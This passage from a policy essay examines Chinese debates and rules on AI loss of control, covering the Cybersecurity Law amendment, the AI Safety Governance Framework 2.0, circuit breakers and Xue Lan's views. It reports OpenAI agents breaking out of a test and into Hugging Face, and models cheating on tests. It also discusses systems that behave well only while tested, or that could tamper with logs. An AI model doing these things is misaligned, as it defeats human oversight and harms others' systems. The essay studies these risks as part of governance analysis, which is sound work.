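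This ambiguity also affects what foreign readers think China is trying to build. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Party now regards general AI as attainable and has made it a policy goal. Some of his evidence supports this well. Zhu's institute, backed by two national ministries, is trying to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Other evidence fits the looser sense better. Anhui province held a competition in "general AI" applications that attracted more than 300 teams, and Inner Mongolia held one for over 120 companies. Most of the entrants were surely finding uses for large models rather than building artificial minds.

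Johnson also reads Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 as a tacit endorsement of general AI, although the official summary does not use the term. Johnson may be right about the leadership's ambitions, but a government that only wanted versatile software for its factories could have issued many of the same documents. He Zhe's "general AI society" belongs to this official vocabulary and calls for the same caution.

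Definitions also explain part of the disagreement about whether AI will replace people. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, told the Beijing conference in June that he firmly believes it won't. He said that a dog's nose is far more sensitive than a person's, yet nobody feels threatened by it. This is a sensible reply to someone who panics because a machine is better at one thing, but it doesn't answer Yi Zeng, who defines superintelligence as surpassing people at everything, including planning. People have little to fear from a dog's sense of smell partly because they are much better than dogs at thinking.

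Some disagreements remain even when everyone defines the terms carefully. Some of these are about facts, such as whether more computing power will keep improving large models and whether developers can recognise a dangerous system before it acts. Li Guojie's preference for bounded intelligence concerns what people ought to build, so two engineers who agreed on every technical forecast could still disagree about it.

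Writers who fear superintelligence do not always describe the same danger. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, finds that philosophers discuss it as an "existential problem", social scientists as an "ontological risk" and natural scientists as a "catastrophic risk". Estimates of how likely these dangers are would not be comparable, because a catastrophe could kill a great many people without changing what it means to be human, or the reverse.

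### What the events of 2026 can test

Wang Jin, an engineering professor at Soochow University, made the forecast with the nearest deadline. When 环球时报 (Global Times) asked him about Elon Musk's view that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humanity, he replied that AI might surpass individuals in particular fields by the end of 2026. But he said it lacked consciousness and emotion and could not soon match humanity's collective wisdom, which includes culture and values.

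The first part was too cautious, because AlphaGo had surpassed the best individuals at Go ten years earlier. How broad the particular fields have become is a more interesting question, and mathematics is a good field to examine. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University, told a forum in Shanghai that AI had shown strong abilities in solving mathematical problems, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026). Wu Hequan describes AI as working by statistics, but this has evidently not confined it to easy problems.

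Alon added that AI was basically using existing methods and had not truly invented new ones. This matters much more for superintelligence, which would have to equal the most original mathematicians, than for general AI, because most people who use mathematics at work never invent a method. The claim is also harder to check than a proof. A computer can verify each step of a proof, but mathematicians may reasonably disagree about whether an unexpected combination of old ideas counts as a new one.

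Machines have also made obvious progress in computer security, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Dong Yinpeng, the chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company, told Global Times that some models had already shown they could attack autonomously. The break-in shows that loss of control, in Li Qiang's broad sense, can happen before a machine equals people at most tasks. It does not show that such a machine is near, since an agent that is excellent at finding weaknesses in software can still be helpless at many ordinary jobs.

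Evidence about self-improvement bears most directly on timing. The 2021 paper placed the critical point at the moment when computers can design intelligence independently, after which they would replace people in AI research. Xue Lan told the Hong Kong forum that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable successors, has already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The other panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it.

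This does not mean that AI has passed the critical point. A system that writes code and runs experiments for human researchers speeds up their work, but they still choose the goals and judge the results. The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical system that no longer needs them. Even so, Xue's observation makes long forecasts less reliable. If the talk's estimate of 15 to 20 years assumed that people would do the research at their usual speed, help from AI could bring the date forward. The difference might be small if the main obstacle is a shortage of chips or electricity, or the lack of a necessary idea.

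Li Guojie's claim about the Transformer is difficult to test for another reason. Developers now combine Transformers with reinforcement learning, search and other software, so if one of these systems succeeded, that would not show that a Transformer could have succeeded alone. A failure would not prove him right either, because the next version might succeed. He would have to specify a task that no such system could ever perform, and "true" general AI is too vague to be that task.

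Wang Jian says that almost all tests measure what a model or agent can do alone, and hardly any measure how well a person and a model work together. His belief that AI will not replace people depends partly on how well they do. If a doctor with an AI system makes better decisions than the system alone, the hospital has a reason to keep the doctor. If the doctor only adds mistakes, the hospital has a reason not to, whatever anyone believes about human dignity. A high score for the model alone does not show which of these is true.

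No test score can settle whether a machine is conscious, and Wang Jin's appeal to culture and emotion cannot be settled that way either. Even if a machine wrote a moving poem, he could still say that it did not mean what it wrote.

He Zhe's talking tree is easier to judge. If it were connected to one of the best current models, it could solve mathematical problems that almost no passer-by could, so in that sense it would already be "smarter than humans". For an official, it matters more whether the tree could also make better plans than a government or hide its purposes from one.

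## What the writers would have government do, and what China already does

He Zhe and Weng want the state to act without waiting for a forecast of how capable AI will become. He Zhe would regulate what connects to large models, while Weng would regulate AI systems and their makers from the design stage until long after an accident. By late 2026 China already had laws, plans and official guidance on some of the same matters, but most of their provisions on loss of control are advisory.

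### Law, plans and advice

China's legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and first amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, extends the law's reach abroad and affirms state support for AI.

It also contains the law's first article on AI, Article 20, which Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes as placing AI governance in a fundamental national security law. But the article gives its tasks to the state. In the English version in HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), it begins "The State supports" and goes on to basic research, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) adds that the amendment provides for better ethical standards,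 stronger risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision. Regulators could build on these general provisions to control dangerous systems, but they do not specify what a company must test or when it must switch a system off.

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023. They require providers to assess the safety of their services, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). A model could pass such an assessment and still deceive its operators on other subjects.

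A more detailed national standard for these services took effect in November 2025. In a note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translator doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, covers loss of control much more fully, but it is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work. Two bodies under the regulator published it: TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency centre. Research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

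The framework's principles include preventing loss of control, which was not among those in the first version of 2024. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang Chenglong (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. An appendix recommends human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

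This advice may become more binding. Four months after the first version appeared, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Labelling is an easy place to start because an inspector can check for a label. A standard for whether people could stop a system that was trying to avoid being stopped would be much harder to write.

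China also has voluntary safety commitments from the AI industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-linked research institute, and others launched a set of commitments for AI companies at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Secrss (2025) reports that these add the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI to commitments the industry published in December 2024. CAICT intends to encourage compliance through disclosure and testing.

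The national emergency response plan, by contrast, directs the central leadership's response to the gravest emergencies and guides officials elsewhere. The Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main contents in February 2025, almost 20 years after the previous plan, according to a Peking University newsletter. The text printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) calls for officials to apply bottom-line thinking and "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维).

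The plan defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or could cause, serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. Its accident category includes nuclear accidents and network, data and information security incidents. AI agents that shut down a region's hospitals by attacking their networks would clearly qualify. A system that was hiding its intentions might also qualify, since potential harm is enough, but officials would first have to know about it.

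| Measure | Force | Who has to act | What it offers against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding | The state | General provision for risk monitoring and safety supervision |
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Providers | Safety assessments, mainly of political content |
| National emergency response plan | Directs officials | Party and government bodies | A response once officials recognise an emergency |
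| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Advice | Nobody is obliged to | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers |
| Industry safety commitments | Voluntary | Companies that sign | A promise to prevent risks from the most advanced AI |

### Before training and before release

He Zhe proposes nothing for these early stages, because his rules apply only once something connects to a finished model. Weng would have developers build in safeguards and outside specialists audit the algorithms, so that nobody releases a system whose decisions people cannot explain or stop.

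The framework's most definite advice on training is to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This would address misuse by making a model less useful to terrorists, but the model could still learn to cheat on its tests, as OpenAI's models did.

Its advice on software versions is more relevant to loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists a mechanism for returning to an earlier version during research and development. If a new round of training made a model behave badly, the developer could go back to a version that didn't. But the developer would first have to notice the bad behavior, and would also have to clear its systems of anything the newer model had left there.

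Weng's safety threshold has a rough counterpart in the framework's risk grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the grades. The grading factors are broad, but they improve on Weng's threshold because he gave officials no unit for measuring it.

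A model's grade will depend heavily on how officials combine the factors. The OpenAI model that carried out most of the July 2026 break-in was very capable but had no public users. A regulator who averaged the factors could give it a moderate grade because its use was so limited. A very capable model should get a high grade even if it has no public users.

Weng and the framework's drafters both rely on evaluating AI systems before release. The drafters call for a national system of AI safety assessment, though Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere. CAICT wrote in a January 2026 report that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional ways of managing network and data security fit AI poorly. Gao Wen's 2021 paper gave a deeper reason for doubt, which is that a system able to recognise a test may behave well only until the test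 ends. Mandatory assessment would still be worth having because it would catch careless developers and ordinary faults, but a pass would not prove that people could control the system.

### At the point of connection

He Zhe would have legislators decide which devices may connect to a large model and on what terms, mainly to prevent social disruption. Jiang Xiaojuan would leave more of these decisions to groups of companies and engineers.

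The framework comes closest to He Zhe's idea at the deployment stage, when it would have developers look for weaknesses in tools made by other companies. This task is narrower, because an engineer can establish that a robot's software is free of known flaws without asking whether a household should have the robot at all. The drafters also want regulators in each sector to adapt the risk grades to their own field, so a health regulator might treat a talking device differently than a transport regulator would. That resembles He Zhe's preference for making rules case by case, except that specialists rather than a central legislature would make most of the rules.

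In August 2025, meanwhile, the State Council told the whole government to aim for over 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. In the same document it asked for AI to be "safe and controllable" (安全可控). The targets leave very little time for He Zhe's method, because even if legislators had begun deliberating over each kind of device when the document appeared, they would have had little more than two years before most of the devices were in use.

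Models that anyone can download are a gap in both men's plans. The framework's drafters recognise that a fault in such a model can pass into every product that other companies build on it, and that criminals can retrain it. They propose stronger assessment of how faults spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Sheehan and Singer are right, because assessing a model cannot remove copies already on private computers. Developers can only reliably stop a dangerous fault before they publish the model.

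### While a system is in use

Weng wants operators to keep adjusting the safety threshold and to show users the current level of risk. Qiu Lin would add a small group of officials to intervene in difficult cases. The framework recommends keeping logs of what a system does and marking its output, so that investigators can trace it. Given the OpenAI break-in, a standard for such logs would also have to require protecting them from the system itself.

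Weng's physical cut-off and the framework's circuit breaker are the closest match between the school's writers and official guidance. Both would let people stop a system whose software no longer obeyed them. Weng would build the cut-off into the design of important systems, while the framework only recommends the circuit breaker.

Requiring that people keep the final decision does not ensure that they decide well. After the alarm at OpenAI in June 2026, people made the final decision and got it wrong. Neither Weng nor the framework, as Sheehan and Singer present it, specifies which warnings must halt a system or gives the power to restart it to someone who does not depend on the test's success.

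Weng's offline backup for city services may be the easiest proposal to put into law. A city government already controls its own services, and an inspector could test the backup by switching the AI off for an hour.

### After an accident

Unusually, Weng gives as much attention to what happens after an accident as to what happens before it. He proposes deposits, lifelong liability and compulsory compensation, which would prevent companies from leaving the costs of their mistakes to other people.

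China's existing emergency plan organises the immediate response during this period. The amended Cybersecurity Law has higher fines, which could apply if a company's AI agents broke into someone else's network, but they would punish the breach rather than the decision to run a system that the company could not control. According to Geopolitechs, the framework also recommends shared databases of risks and channels for public complaints. A shared database would be particularly useful for AI, because a fault that one company discovers may exist in every product built on the same model.

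One advantage of a deposit over a fine is that the state already holds the money if the company goes bankrupt. But Weng wants the deposit to match the worst damage the machines could do, and his worst case is the collapse of social order, which no company could pay for. Financial penalties work for accidents that a company can pay for and survive, but for anything larger the state has to rely on the earlier stages.

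### Pauses, limits and faster development

Neither He Zhe nor Weng proposes a general pause in AI development. Weng's worldwide freeze comes closest, but it would only work with an international agreement, which he does not describe. He Zhe would restrict where people use AI, but not how capable it becomes.

Scientists outside the school have gone further. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and Gao Wen would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. Li Guojie prefers "bounded intelligence", which would also keep many systems limited, but through engineering judgement rather than law.

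The idea that faster development is a form of safety has some support in Chinese law and politics. Yang Jianlei's worry about foreign chips and software reflects this idea, since a country that cannot make its own AI can lose access to it. The Cybersecurity Law reflects it too. Its new language supports both using AI to strengthen cybersecurity and making AI programs more secure, according to a note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025).

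There is a good argument for this. If attackers have AI that finds weaknesses in software, defenders need AI that finds them first. But attack and defense require the same skills. OpenAI's agents were working on security problems when they broke out of their test, so building a better defender can also mean building a system that is more dangerous if people lose control of it. CAICT is more cautious and compares AI development to a flywheel that needs a "safety core" inside it. On this view, growth can't last without safety, and speed alone does not make AI safe.

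### Xue Lan on China's responsibility

The policy scholar Xue Lan discussed these questions more fully in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, at the end of July 2026. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, published an English translation. Xue divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and considers loss of control the most worrying. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while the effects on society are only starting because most of society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

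The interviewer suggested that calling AI a partner would mean recognising it as an agent in its own right. Xue accepted the word "partner" in the sense that neither side is the other's master, but insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control. It is hard to hold both views, because a partner that people can switch off at any time is closer to a subordinate. Xue states the demand for control more clearly, and adds that people must never hand value judgements over to AI.

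Xue also said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he did not answer directly. He described AI that would keep improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and said this stage "must be avoided". This amounts to a limit on capability, though he did not propose a law to enforce it.

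In December he told the Hong Kong forum that AI was already helping to build its successors. The two statements are consistent, because engineers are still involved. But their share of the work can shrink gradually, and a company might pass Xue's limit without any one step looking like a decision to do so. A workable rule would have to specify which decisions in AI research people must continue to make, and would need inspectors with access to the laboratories.

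Xue argues that China has a responsibility to help work out how to live with AI, because it is now among the leaders of an industrial revolution for the first time. Britain and other early industrial countries had to make this adjustment to new machines themselves, often painfully, while China received those technologies once they were mature. He expects little from the United States at present.

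He also praises China for introducing laws quickly when a problem emerges. That may be true of its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which appeared in 2021 and 2022. But in the same interview he says that lawmaking has to be careful and slow, that governance tends to lag behind AI, and that past experience will not solve the new problems. Waiting for a problem to emerge is reasonable with deepfakes, because a government can still label or remove them, but it is a poor plan for a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

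### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Xue also helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025 during an international AI summit. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Those institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

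Singer and colleagues found that, at least in its first months, it mainly represented China in talks abroad. It also advises the government but showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself. Some of its members do run tests, including for whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. The network structure spared the government from choosing among rival institutions, but it also left no single body with the power to hold back a dangerous model.

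The people involved appear to take loss of control seriously. Andrew Yao, a central figure, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would certainly "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Yet Singer and colleagues think the government probably gives its support more because it wants to take part in international discussions than because it shares fears like his.

CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs expects China to rely instead on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed. Xue told *People's Daily* that this organisation would put ideas into practice alongside the United Nations without replacing it.

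### Whether the school's authors influenced policy

Some official measures resemble what He Zhe and Weng proposed, and some of them came after the proposals. Weng submitted his paper on 9 April 2025 and revised it on 29 May, according to its title page. Framework 2.0, which includes circuit breakers, appeared in September. He Zhe predicted early in 2025 that AI would be available almost everywhere, and the State Council set its targets in August.

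This sequence is weak evidence of influence, because most of the shared ideas predate both texts. In 2021, a science ministry committee published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. China's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of a stop button in 2023, and the first version of the framework, in September 2024, mentioned AI that might become self-aware and escape control. The emergency plan used the phrase "bottom-line thinking" about six weeks before Weng submitted his paper. If there was any borrowing, Weng more likely took the phrase from the Party than the Party from him.

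The Party also has its own reason to care about control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Officials could therefore easily arrive at the idea of a circuit breaker without having read Weng.

Two published accounts of who wrote the measures do not mention He Zhe or Weng. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* names the main drafters as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and the legislature's legal affairs commission. Sheehan and Singer trace the framework to the internet regulator and its experts. Both accounts describe institutions and only a few individuals, so either scholar could still have played a smaller part.

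The evidence is better for Xue. He chaired the committee that published the 2021 norms, so his connection with that text is on record, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. His connection with later policy is less certain. Singer and colleagues suggest that a speech by Xi shows that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership, but this inference is again based mostly on resemblance.

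In 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law. DigiChina's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), describes it as an unofficial scholars' draft. Readers can compare it with later legislation clause by clause, but a match would not prove that the draft influenced the law, since it could have several explanations. Geopolitechs has the impression that the intense academic debate on AI governance has had limited effect on policy.

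Convincing evidence that He Zhe or Weng influenced policy would be a place in a drafting group, a citation in an official explanation of a rule, or an advisory report that an official acknowledged using. The public might not know about such a report. Influence on public standards is easier to check because Chinese national standards normally list the institutions and people who drafted them, and the planned standard for grading AI risks will probably do the same.
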